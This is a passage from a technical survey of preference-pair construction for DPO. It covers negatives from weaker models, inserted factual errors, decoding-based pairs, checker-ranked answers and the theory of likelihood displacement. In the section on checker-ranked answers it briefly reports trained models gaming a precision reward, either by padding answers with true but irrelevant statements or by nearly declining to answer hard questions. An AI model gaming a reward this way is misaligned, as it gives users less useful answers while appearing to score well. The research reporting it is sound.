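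Labeling responses by their source marks every habit of the preferred source as good. Such labels made models worse in Huang and Goyal's Gemma experiment and in CLAIR's control with GPT-4-turbo's answers. Geng and colleagues' recipe faces the same risk but improved the model. One difference is that they always paired two models from one family, which probably share much of their tone and formatting. Even so, the 3B model sometimes reasons step by step where the 1.5B model only states an answer, and the smallest models sometimes repeat themselves until they hit the length limit. Rejected responses from Qwen 0.5B averaged 1,318 tokens, against 777 for the chosen ones, so part of what the model learns from these pairs may be to avoid rambling.

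### Are these negatives hard?

Rejected responses from weaker models or contrasting prompts are mostly easy negatives by edit distance, because the two responses in each pair are written separately, even when the same model writes both. Geng and colleagues used a general-purpose embedding model to compare chosen and rejected responses and found a low similarity of about 0.12, both for their weak pairs and for Tülu 3's own pairs.

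Contrasting prompts deliberately produce easy negatives, with a large reward gap between the two responses. MuSC's negatives are harder because the two responses may differ in only one requirement. They are probably also hard in the sense that the model gives them high probability, since a model that often ignores constraints could easily have written the rejected response to the full instruction. With altered instructions, a judge who reads the prompt carefully sees a large reward gap, but one who looks only at writing quality sees almost none.

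When the rejected response comes from a weaker model, the quality gap depends on which two models the developer picks. Geng and colleagues tested how much this gap matters by forming all 21 pairs of the seven Qwen 2.5 sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, training Tülu-3-8B-SFT on each pair, and having GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Scores after training rose with the average reward gap up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. The quality of the chosen responses also stopped mattering much once it reached the starting model's level. Pan and colleagues found nearly the reverse, that the quality of the chosen responses mattered and the quality of the rejected ones hardly did. Their gaps may already have been large enough for scores to level off, but that wouldn't explain why the two studies disagree about the chosen responses.

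Only two of the 21 pairs made the model worse. Both used the 72B model's answers as the chosen responses, with the 32B or 14B model's answers as the rejected ones. These rejected responses were far better than Tülu-3-8B-SFT could write, and the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was training the model to avoid good behaviour.

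## How are factual errors turned into rejected responses?

Accuracy can mean faithfulness or truth. A summary is faithful if its source document supports everything in it, and an answer is true if it matches the world. If a newspaper article gives the wrong date for a fire, a summary that silently corrects the date is true but unfaithful. Pairs that train faithfulness are easier to build because the source is in the prompt, so a developer can check an altered date against it. For truth, someone has to look up the correct date.

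Factual errors make natural near misses because changing a name or a figure barely affects a sentence's grammar, tone or length, and a reader who doesn't know the facts can't see the error. Ordinary preference data can therefore reward such errors. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a confident answer that names Sydney as the capital of Australia, which annotators may prefer to the single word "Canberra".

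Suppose an article reports that the council voted to pay a firm named Harlow £4 million to repair the Mill Street bridge. A summary could go wrong in these ways:

| Error | Summary |
|---|---|
| None | The council will pay Harlow £4 million to repair the Mill Street bridge. |
| Entity | The council will pay Barlow £4 million to repair the Mill Street bridge. |
| Number | The council will pay Harlow £6 million to repair the Mill Street bridge. |
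| Relation | Harlow will pay the council £4 million to repair the Mill Street bridge. |
| Unsupported addition | The council will pay Harlow £4 million to repair the Mill Street bridge by next summer. |

The relation error uses exactly the same words as the correct summary, so a check that only compares vocabulary would miss it. The unsupported addition may be true, and then it is a fault only if the aim is faithfulness to the source. The addition also makes the rejected response longer, which could teach the model to write shorter responses.

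### Asking a language model to insert the errors

The most direct method is to have a language model add errors to a correct answer. Meta did this in 2024 for the image-and-text version of Llama 3. According to its report, a text-only language model edited conversations from the SFT data, for instance by changing an object or adding a mistake to a calculation. The edited version became the rejected response and the original the chosen one. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) gets errors from the image-and-text model itself by instructing it to rely on its language priors and partly ignore the image. The resulting mistakes should be closer to those the model makes unprompted.

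*A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data* (2025) used GPT-4o to write "marginally wrong" versions of medical answers, producing about 131,000 pairs. Each rejected answer got an error type drawn at random from a list of twelve. Some types concern facts or logic, but others are spelling mistakes, poor style, excessive length and excessive brevity. Drawing at random helps because overlong and overly short rejected answers push the length of the model's answers in opposite directions, but a pair whose only fault is spelling teaches the model nothing about medicine.

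Where the false detail comes from also matters. When *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* has to edit a correct list, it takes the wrong items from the same pair of narratives, so the model can't rule them out for being absent from the source.

In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models to summarise news articles, using rejected summaries that combined entity errors with unsupported additions. A standard program finds the names, dates and amounts in a reference summary, and a language model replaces them with close but different values. Llama-3.1-8B then paraphrases part of the altered summary and is encouraged to add details. The replacement prompt contains only a list of items, so the model choosing the new values doesn't see the sentences they must fit.

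To measure faithfulness, GPT-4o splits a summary into separate statements, and the score is the share of them that the source supports. Lakara and colleagues varied the amount of error in the training data for the 0.5-billion-parameter model:

| Errors in the rejected summaries | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| None inserted | 0.73 |
| Replaced entities | 0.71 |
| Replaced entities, one sentence paraphrased | 0.77 |
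| Replaced entities, at least half the sentences paraphrased | 0.71 |
| Replaced entities, both levels of paraphrasing | 0.74 |

They conclude that too much inserted error weakens the training, because the model starts to learn the style of the chosen summary instead of its accuracy. That fits the argument for near misses, but the evidence is weak. The best and worst rows are only about 1.5 standard deviations apart, given a standard deviation of 0.04 for this model's DPO score. Replacing entities alone didn't help, perhaps because the model already copied names from the source fairly well and its real errors were embellishments, but the gap is too small to support much speculation about why.

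Lakara and colleagues also tested whether pairing each chosen summary with three rejected summaries works better than pairing it with one. The three contained increasing amounts of paraphrasing. One variant of the loss averages over the rejected summaries, and another uses a softmax.

| Model size (parameters) | Untrained | SFT | DPO, one rejected | Average over three | Softmax over three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
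| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | n/a | n/a |

Training with one rejected summary worked at least as well as training with three in every comparison, and Lakara and colleagues conclude that "less is more". But the differences are about one standard deviation or less. The extra summaries are also more heavily corrupted, so the test can't separate the effect of using more summaries from the effect of using worse ones. A fairer test would use three summaries with one small error each.

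In models with 3 billion or more parameters, DPO on the corrupted summaries did not lead to more faithful summaries than SFT on the correct ones. These larger models already made few errors, so DPO had little to correct.

### Pairing a reliable decoding method with an unreliable one

A developer can also get errors without asking for them by changing how the model picks its words. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at each step. Beam search keeps several likely partial texts at each step and returns the most likely complete text it finds. Temperature sampling draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. Earlier studies found that beam search produces more faithful summaries than random sampling.

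Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*, used this to build preference pairs without annotators or checkers. For each document, the model's beam-search summary is the chosen response and its randomly sampled summary is the rejected one. They tested the method on Reddit posts and BBC articles with three models of 6 or 7 billion parameters. Their main measure was AlignScore, an automatic score for how well a source supports a summary. The table gives results on the Reddit posts.

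| Model | Greedy, before | Greedy, after | Beam search, before | Beam search, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 83.54 | 86.82 | 89.21 | 91.61 |
| Mistral | 82.74 | 89.39 | 87.85 | 92.12 |
| LLaMA2 | 77.68 | 78.03 | 84.92 | 85.33 |

Training improved every model, though LLaMA2 only slightly. But for GPT-J and LLaMA2, switching from greedy decoding to beam search without training raised the score more than training did under greedy decoding. Training seems to provide part of the gain that beam search would have given, plus a smaller additional gain.

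On GPT-J, the method beat DPO trained on human preference pairs by 91.61 to 88.12. But GPT-3.5 preferred the method's beam-search summaries to the DPO model's in only 47.3% of comparisons, and people preferred them in 51 of 100. AlignScore clearly favoured each model on half of those 100 posts, and people agreed with it on 69. Choi and colleagues suggest that their method's summaries may be less fluent.

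Most of the rejected summaries in the GPT-J run were close to random words rather than near misses, because the team sampled them at a temperature of 5, which greatly flattens the probabilities. Their average AlignScore was about 25, against 89 for the chosen ones. When the team tried a much closer pair, with the greedy summary as the rejected response, the model collapsed. AlignScore fell to 51.96, and the overlap with reference summaries fell from 26.74 to 0.87.

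Choi and colleagues blame the similarity of the two summaries. Another possible cause is that a greedy summary consists of the model's most probable word at every step, so penalising it discourages those words. The greedy summaries were also nearly as good as the beam-search ones, so the pairs contained little information about faithfulness.

The team also reversed the pairs, marking the near-random text as chosen and the beam-search summary as rejected. Surprisingly, AlignScore fell only from 89.21 to 87.59. This may be because near-random text starts with such a low log-probability that a slight change to the model can move it by many units. The loss would then flatten out before the model's ordinary behaviour changed much. If so, very easy pairs are fairly safe partly because the model learns little from them.

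Over three rounds, the team repeated the procedure with new chosen summaries from the latest model, lowering the sampling temperature from 5 to 3 to 1. The summaries became more faithful, but they also copied more text from the source. In one example, the third-round summary was nearly the same as the post's title. Copying is a safe way to be faithful, so a developer who measures only faithfulness may end up with a model that extracts sentences instead of summarising.

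### Training for truth with inserted errors

Chaduvula and colleagues used inserted errors to train models to answer more accurately, without a source document. They started from about 80,000 general preference pairs and had GPT-4o-mini label each response as factual or not. They also had a language model rewrite correct answers to include two or three subtle errors while still sounding fluent and confident. Whenever a chosen response had errors and the rejected one had none, they swapped the two. Of the final 45,000 pairs, 20,000 had one factual answer and one faulty one, and the rest had two factual or two faulty answers.

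Their method, F-DPO, also changes the loss for the 20,000 mixed pairs by subtracting a constant, $\lambda = 100$, from the change in the log-probability gap:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(m-\beta\lambda\big)$$

where $m$ is the usual DPO margin. At a beta of 0.1, this subtracts 10, so a pair's weight in the gradient starts near 1 instead of at one half, and it falls to one half only after the gap has widened by 100. The factual pairs therefore keep pushing on the model long after ordinary DPO would have eased off.

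GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' answers for accuracy from 0 to 10. The hallucination rate is the percentage of answers that scored below 5.

| Model | Own test set, untrained | Own test set, DPO | Own test set, F-DPO | AlpacaEval, untrained | AlpacaEval, F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 15.4 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
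| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 8.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8 | 14.2 | 11.6 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate of five of the seven models on the team's own test set, while F-DPO lowered it for six. But most of F-DPO's benefit disappeared on AlpacaEval, where three models got slightly worse. Qwen3-8B, which improved most on the team's test set, also became slightly less helpful on AlpacaEval, dropping from 8.21 to 8.00 out of 10.

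F-DPO's factuality test may not measure truth very well. In one of the team's examples, a user asks for help bypassing an agency's encryption. The DPO model goes along with the request, and the judge gives it a factuality score of 1 on the grounds that the response promotes illegal acts. F-DPO's model mostly refuses and gets a 9. Part of the gain may therefore come from refusing harmful requests more often. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and scored the results, so any blind spots it has would affect both.

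TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, gives more independent evidence. Qwen2.5-14B chose the single correct option on 50.0% of questions before training, 47.2% after DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. SFT on factual answers lowered its score to 39.3%, so the contrast with faulty answers seems to matter here.

### Ranking the model's own answers with a checker

Inserted errors may be easier to spot than a model's own. Chaduvula and colleagues didn't compare the two, but Wu, Kapur and colleagues found that models trained on inserted errors in arithmetic and Sudoku often missed real ones. Developers can avoid this problem by sampling a model's own answers, as they do in mathematics, but a long factual answer has no final result to check. So they use a checker that breaks the answer into claims and looks for evidence for each.

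In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of about 4,000 questions. They scored the answers with VeriScore, which extracts the verifiable claims, searches Google and has a language model decide whether the results support each claim. An answer's factual precision is the share of its claims that are supported. For each question, they paired the two answers with the largest gap in precision and used the less precise one as the rejected response, provided the gap exceeded 0.1 and the lengths differed by no more than 10%. They added the length rule because accurate answers tend to be shorter. About 3,700 pairs met both conditions.

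The table shows averages over six sets of questions that call for long answers. The last column gives each trained model's win rate against the untrained model, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training | Precision (%) | Correct claims per answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 23.5 | n/a |
| SFT on the most precise answers | 55.9 | 17.5 | 51.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8 | 25.7 | 37.8 |
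| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |

SFT made the answers more accurate but cut the number of correct claims by a quarter. DPO recovered the lost detail and raised precision further, but GPT-4o usually preferred the untrained model's answers. The reinforcement learning run reached the same precision without this problem because its reward also included a judge's assessment of overall quality. When the team removed the judge and rewarded precision and detail, precision rose to 74.5% and the number of correct claims to 38.3, but the win rate fell to 36.9% because the model padded its answers with true statements that had little to do with the question.

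In an early run, a model asked about a particular immigration lawyer gave his profession, said details of his work weren't readily available, and then listed correct facts about immigration law. This is close to declining to answer, yet it would score very well on precision. The main results of this study and of F-DPO do not include how often the models decline, so neither shows how much of the improvement comes from attempting fewer hard questions.

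*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also ranks sampled answers by their claims, but draws them from models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and pairs the best with the worst. This gives a wider range of quality, but the larger models probably write more of the chosen responses, which brings back the risk that the trained model learns their style.

### Facts the model does not know

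A chosen response from a stronger model or a reference answer may contain facts that the model being trained doesn't know. Suppose the model doesn't know what the bridge repair cost and has no article to consult. Training it to prefer "£4 million" to "£6 million" doesn't discourage guessing, because both responses state a figure confidently. Chen and colleagues cite several studies in which training on unfamiliar facts increased hallucination, and they recommend training on a model's own answers for this reason. Faithful summarisation largely avoids the problem because the correct figure is in the prompt.

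Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, continue pretraining a model on many paraphrases of new documents, then use preference training to help it retrieve the facts it has stored. The chosen response is a reference answer, and the rejected one is the model's own answer to the same question. Because the model had already learned much of the material, about two-thirds of its answers agreed with the reference on the facts. Those pairs differ only in style. Ordinary DPO on them makes the model less likely to produce correct facts, and it didn't improve accuracy.

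Their remedy uses a judge to find the pairs in which the rejected response is factually correct and reverses their labels. The reversed pairs get a weight of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of pairs with a real factual error. If $p$ is one third, the weight is one half. One third of the data then pushes the model towards the reference style at full strength, and two-thirds push it away at half strength. These effects cancel, while the training signal from the factual errors remains. The cancellation is exact only at the start of training and only if the difference in style is about the same in every pair. With this change, DPO did improve accuracy. On a test of facts that change over time, the model reached an overall accuracy of 98.2%.

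*DA-DPO* (2026) found signs of the same problem in image-and-text training. It sorted pairs into four groups by estimated reward gap and ran DPO on each group separately. Hallucination fell most in the group with the second-smallest gaps. The paper attributes this to noise in the smallest-gap group, including rejected answers that were correct.

### What automatic checkers miss

Every method that ranks or filters answers depends on the accuracy of its checker. Lakara and colleagues tested their GPT-4o score on 836 summaries that people had already checked for unsupported statements. Clean summaries scored higher on average (0.97) than faulty ones (0.81), but at least one faulty summary got a perfect 1.00 and at least one clean summary got only 0.50. A developer who used this score to pick chosen responses would let some errors through.

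Checking claims one at a time also misses some kinds of error. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) points out that a flat list of claims can't represent the order of events, how facts belong together, or how fully an answer covers its subject. If an answer describes a resignation and a merger correctly but puts them in the wrong order, each claim will pass. Pairs ranked by such a checker therefore contain few clean examples of ordering errors, and the chosen response may itself have one. Many checkers also rely on web searches, which add noise.

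*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) draws its preference labels from several automatic metrics. Using several should help if they make different mistakes, but not if they all miss the same ones. Human checking would settle more cases, but Chen and colleagues estimated that it would cost about $4 per long answer and did not use it. Checking ten answers to each of their 4,000 questions would have cost about $160,000.

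## Why can similar pairs make the chosen response less likely?

DPO can lower its loss while making both responses less likely. Razin and colleagues define likelihood displacement as occurring when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses in the training data. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both responses towards zero.

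When the chosen response loses probability, other responses gain it. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if the responses that gain are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. A model that becomes less likely to write one particular good essay may write other good essays instead. In arithmetic only a few responses are right, so almost any displacement is catastrophic. They count earlier reports of DPO lowering maths scores as examples. Catastrophic displacement can also happen when many answers are acceptable. In one of their experiments, a model trained to refuse harmful requests ended up refusing fewer of them.

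### Training on a single word

The simplest experiments used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a given statement, with one-token answers. Razin and colleagues first ran SFT with the chosen tokens as the right answers, then ran DPO on one randomly selected prompt. They repeated this ten times with different prompts. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over the ten runs, and the main tokens that gained probability.

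| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Gained, similar meaning | Gained, different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" | n/a |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other spellings of "yes" | n/a |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other spellings of "no" | yes, Yeah |
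| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" | n/a |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other spellings of "sure" | Maybe, No, Never |

The largest fall in the table, Llama's from 0.99 to 0.03, is harmless because the probability moved to versions of "yes" with different capitalization or a leading space. The chosen token's probability alone therefore doesn't show whether training has gone wrong. In the harmful cases, the chosen and rejected tokens mean nearly the same thing. For example, when OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", "Yes" became much more likely.

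Other researchers had attributed displacement, the fall in the chosen response's probability, to long responses, large datasets or models too small to fit the data. None of these explanations applies to an 8-billion-parameter model learning one word for one prompt.

### A toy model with one moving number

A small calculation shows how this can happen. A language model computes each token's logit as the inner product of the hidden embedding and the token's output vector. Suppose the hidden embedding and the output vectors are single numbers, with output vectors of 1 for "No", 2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". Suppose also that training can change only the hidden embedding, and that the tokens' starting probabilities are 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, in that order.

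The logit of "No" minus the logit of "Never" is (1 − 2) times the hidden embedding, so DPO increases this difference by lowering the embedding. Lowering it by one unit reduces the logit of "No" by 1 and the logit of "Never" by 2, and raises the third token's logit by 1.

| | No | Never | Yes | Log-probability gap, No minus Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.14 |
| After one unit | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 3.14 |
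| After two units | 0.24 | 0.004 | 0.76 | 4.14 |

The gap widens by 1 each time, so the DPO loss keeps falling, but after two units the model's most likely answer is "Yes". In this toy model, "Never" is a stronger version of "No", so the model can lower "Never" faster than "No" only by moving away from both, toward "Yes".

If the pair is "No" over "Yes" instead, training raises the hidden embedding. After a one-unit increase, the probabilities are 0.75 for "No", 0.24 for "Never" and 0.01 for "Yes". "No" still loses probability, but that probability goes to "Never", which has the same meaning, so the shift is harmless.

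A real hidden embedding has thousands of dimensions, so there are many ways to separate "No" from "Never" without moving towards "Yes". But the gradient follows the difference between the two tokens' output vectors. Razin and colleagues found that a large part of this difference often lies at right angles to the chosen token's output vector, so the update can favour tokens that have little to do with the chosen one.

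### The theorem for one-token answers

Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for a single prompt with one-token responses. They treat the hidden embedding $h$ and the output vectors $W_z$ as the parameters that training adjusts, and they assume very small gradient steps. With DPO, the chosen token's log-probability then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\pi(y^+ \mid x)=\beta\,\sigma(-m)\Big[\big\langle W_{y^+}-\bar W,\;W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}\big\rangle+\big(1-\pi(y^+ \mid x)+\pi(y^- \mid x)\big)\lVert h\rVert^2\Big]$$

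where $\bar W$ is the average of all output vectors, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities, and $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is the inner product.

The term with $\lVert h\rVert^2$ comes from changing the output vectors and is never negative, so the chosen token's probability could never fall if the hidden embedding stayed fixed. This counts against Ren and Sutherland's 2024 suggestion that the fall happens because pushing down the rejected token moves probability towards tokens that are already likely. They analysed a model with a fixed hidden embedding, where the upward push on the chosen token always outweighs that effect.

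The inner product inside the brackets comes from moving the hidden embedding, and it can be negative. Razin and colleagues show that the chosen token falls faster the larger this quantity is:

$$\langle W_{y^+},W_{y^-}\rangle+\sum_{z\neq y^+,y^-}\pi(z \mid x)\,\langle W_z,\;W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}\rangle$$

The left part is large when the chosen and rejected tokens have similar output vectors. The sum is large when the output vectors of other likely tokens point in the direction of the push. Up to a shared additive constant, each of these tokens gains log-probability in proportion to $\langle W_z, W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}\rangle$. For "Yes" in the toy model, this inner product is (−1)(−1) = 1.

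The fall can also start slowly, as it does in the toy model. The average output vector at the start is 0.85 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 − 0.05 × 1 = 1, which equals the output vector of "No", so at first "No" doesn't move. As "Yes" gains, the average rises and "No" falls faster, losing 0.04 in the first half unit and 0.14 in the next. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a similar pattern: the chosen response's log-probability rises slowly and then declines, while the rejected one's falls throughout. A developer who checks the chosen response only early in training could miss the problem.

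### The CHES score

Longer responses can cause displacement in another way, because every position in every response uses the same table of output vectors. To make a rejected token less likely, training subtracts a multiple of the hidden embedding at that position from the token's output vector. This also changes the token's logit at any position with a similar hidden embedding, including positions in the chosen response.

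The exact formula for this effect has a coefficient between −2 and 2 for each pair of positions. Razin and colleagues found that the coefficients were mostly positive on two standard preference datasets, so they set them all to 1. The result is the CHES score:

$$\text{CHES}_x(y^+,y^-)=\langle S^+,S^-\rangle-\lVert S^+\rVert^2,\qquad S^{\pm}=\sum_{k}h_{x,\,y^{\pm}_{<k}}$$

Here $S^+$ and $S^-$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings at all positions of the chosen and rejected responses. The product $\langle S^+,S^-\rangle$ estimates how much training against the rejected response lowers the chosen response's probability, and $\lVert S^+\rVert^2$ estimates how much training on the chosen response raises it. A higher score predicts more displacement.

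If the two responses are identical, $S^+$ equals $S^-$ and the score is exactly 0, which is correct because exact duplicates don't change the model. A near-miss response of the same length has nearly the same sum, so its score is usually close to 0.

Many pairs score higher than that. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings of different responses are positive, so each extra token in the rejected response usually raises the score. Suppose that all hidden embeddings have length 1 and point the same way. A chosen response of 100 tokens then scores 100 × 150 − 100², or 5,000, against a rejected response of 150 tokens, and −5,000 against one of 50. Razin and colleagues found that in real data, too, the rejected response was often the longer one in high-scoring pairs. By this score, a long, rambling rejected response that shares hardly a phrase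 with the chosen one can be worse than a near miss.

A length-normalised version of the score divides each sum by the number of tokens, so it compares average embeddings. Near misses rank much higher on this version. If the two average embeddings have the same norm, the normalised score is at most 0, and it equals 0 only when the averages are identical. Filtering data by the normalised score will probably remove many near misses that the original score would keep.

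Neither version suits near misses perfectly because of how CHES treats the coefficients. In the egg-box example (48 against 46), the model gives the 8 a probability of 0.90 and the 6 a probability of 0.06. The exact coefficient between the two responses at that digit is about −0.15, so the contrast makes the chosen response more likely. CHES uses +1 instead, so it counts the contrast as making the chosen response less likely. One such position hardly matters in a pair of separate essays, but in a near miss that position makes one answer better than the other.

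### The dispute over edit distance

Before CHES, the leading explanation was a small edit distance between the two responses. In 2024 Pal and colleagues showed in controlled settings that DPO can lower the chosen response's probability when the two texts differ by only a few tokens. Razin and colleagues tested whether this holds for ordinary preference data. They scored every pair in UltraFeedback with CHES, length-normalised edit distance, and the inner product of the two responses' last hidden embeddings. For each measure, they ranked the pairs from least to most similar and took 512 pairs around each of five points in the ranking. They trained a model with DPO on each set separately and recorded how the average log-probability of the set's chosen responses changed.

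CHES perfectly ranked the sets by degree of displacement on every model. The sets with the highest scores had severe displacement, and in the sets with the lowest scores the chosen responses became more likely. Neither of the other measures predicted displacement. The chosen responses became more likely in almost all the sets selected with those measures, and the few decreases in likelihood were small. The results were similar on a second dataset, AlpacaFarm, and with IPO in place of DPO.

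This is good evidence that edit distance doesn't explain displacement in ordinary data, but weaker evidence about pairs like 48 and 46. The two responses in an UltraFeedback pair are usually written separately, so even the 512 closest pairs may include few near misses. The comparison also leaves out the difference in length between the two responses. CHES rises with that difference, so it would be useful to know how much of its success a simple word count could match.

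### Entangled gradients

A controlled experiment on near misses comes from Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*. They start from the gradients instead of the embeddings. Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to all the model's parameters. After one small DPO step, the log-probabilities change by approximately

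$$\Delta^+\approx C\big(\lVert g^+\rVert^2-\langle g^+,g^-\rangle\big),\qquad \Delta^-\approx C\big(\langle g^+,g^-\rangle-\lVert g^-\rVert^2\big)$$

where $C$ is a positive number that combines the learning rate, beta and the pair's weight. Each response's change depends on the other's gradient through the inner product. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement. The gap always widens or stays the same, because its change is $C\lVert g^+-g^-\rVert^2$, but the two responses can move in three ways:

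| $\lVert g^+\rVert^2$ | $\lVert g^-\rVert^2$ | $\langle g^+,g^-\rangle$ | Change in chosen | Change in rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 3 | +1 | −6 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 |

The numbers are invented and leave out the factor $C$. The bottom row is also a problem if training was meant to stop the model from writing the rejected response.

Similar gradients can make the chosen response less likely only if the rejected response's gradient is longer. If the two gradients have the same length, their inner product can't exceed either squared length, so neither response's probability moves the wrong way. Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected response's gradient is often longer. A rejected response plausibly has a larger gradient when it is longer, which fits the link between CHES and length, or when the model assigns it a lower probability.

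When the gradients are almost the same, the chosen response's log-probability can fall by much more than the gap between the two responses widens. In an extreme case, $g^-$ points the same way as $g^+$ but is 10% longer. If $g^+$ has length 1, the chosen response's log-probability changes by 1 − 1.1 = −0.1 and the rejected one's by 1.1 − 1.21 = −0.11, so the gap widens by only 0.01, a tenth of what the chosen response loses. This may explain how near duplicates can do harm when exact duplicates do none. It may also be why the summarisation model of Choi and colleagues collapsed when they paired beam-search summaries with greedy ones.

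Most near misses are less extreme, because the differing token makes the two responses' gradients differ. Yuan and colleagues analyse pairs that differ by one token in the middle. They show that one DPO step leaves the probability of the shared opening unchanged, makes the differing token in the chosen response more likely, and makes the shared tokens after it less likely. They treat the logits as the parameters and assume that the shared ending is more likely under the model after the right token than after the wrong one.

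In the egg-box pair, suppose that each of the ten words after the number has a probability of 0.8 after "48" and 0.7 after "46", and that a push on a word in one text carries over fully to the same word in the other. The log-probability of the 8 in the chosen response rises by 1 − 0.90 + 0.06 = 0.16 (again leaving out $C$). If we treat all the alternatives to each word as one, each of the ten words loses 0.04, so the log-probability of the whole chosen response falls by 0.24, while that of the rejected response falls by 2.44. With fewer than four words after the number, the chosen response would have become more likely.

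Yuan and colleagues tested this prediction by training GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, to label the sentiment of tweets. The right label was the chosen response and the opposite label was the rejected one. The chosen response became more likely when the responses were only "Positive" or "Negative". It became less likely when both responses continued with the word "sentiment", and even less likely when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients of the words that differed between the two responses pointed in opposing directions, while the gradients of some identical words were almost the same.

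These results are compatible with both sides of the dispute. Pairs with a tiny edit distance can cause displacement, as Pal and colleagues found. But all the pairs in these results differ by one word, and the change in the chosen response's likelihood ranged from a rise to a clear fall, depending on how much shared text followed that word. Edit distance ignores the position of the edit, so it would be a poor predictor of displacement even among near misses.

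The two experiments still disagree about pairs of opposites. The chosen label became more likely in GPT-2's one-word test, but "Yes" became less likely in all three of Razin and colleagues' models when they trained it against "No". This may be because the models and tasks differ in many ways, or because "Yes" had a probability of at least 0.96 before DPO, which left it little room to rise. Neither experiment was designed to separate these explanations.

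### Spillover between prompts

A chosen response can also lose probability because of other pairs in the dataset. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, took one gradient step on a single pair. The chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely. A response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely, and the probability of unrelated responses barely changed. When they took one step on many pairs at once, many of the chosen responses became less likely.

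Their theory assumes that responses are independent, in which case a chosen response that always wins its comparisons must become more likely. They therefore attribute the falls in likelihood to semantic correlation, where an update meant for one response also changes the likelihood of others with related meanings. The reverse pairs in *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* address a similar spillover, in which a model learned to avoid certain answers almost regardless of the prompt.

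Razin and colleagues work out the size of this effect for one-token answers. Another pair's influence on the chosen token is proportional to the inner product of the two prompts' hidden embeddings, which was positive for all the prompts they checked, and to a coefficient:

$$\alpha=\mathbb{1}[y^+=\tilde y^+]-\mathbb{1}[y^+=\tilde y^-]+\pi(\tilde y^- \mid x)-\pi(\tilde y^+ \mid x)$$

Here $\tilde y^+$ and $\tilde y^-$ are the chosen and rejected tokens of the other pair, and each $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the tokens in its brackets match and 0 otherwise. With the starting probabilities of the toy model, the chosen "No" gets these pushes from pairs that belong to other prompts:

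| Other prompt's pair | Coefficient for "No" |
|---|---|
| No over Yes | +0.20 |
| Yes over No | −0.20 |
| Yes over Maybe | −0.05 |

Training on a pair that has "No" as the rejected response makes "No" less likely. The effect in the last row is less obvious because that pair doesn't contain "No". Training on it makes "Yes" more likely for every similar prompt, which takes some probability away from "No". Each decrease is small, but a dataset can contain thousands of such pairs.

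Spillover can't be the whole cause, because the single-word experiments had only one pair. Findings for single pairs may differ because of the length of training. Kim and colleagues looked at one step, whereas Razin and colleagues recorded the largest fall over a whole run. In the toy model, the chosen answer's probability can hold steady at first and fall later.

### High starting probabilities and the shape of the loss

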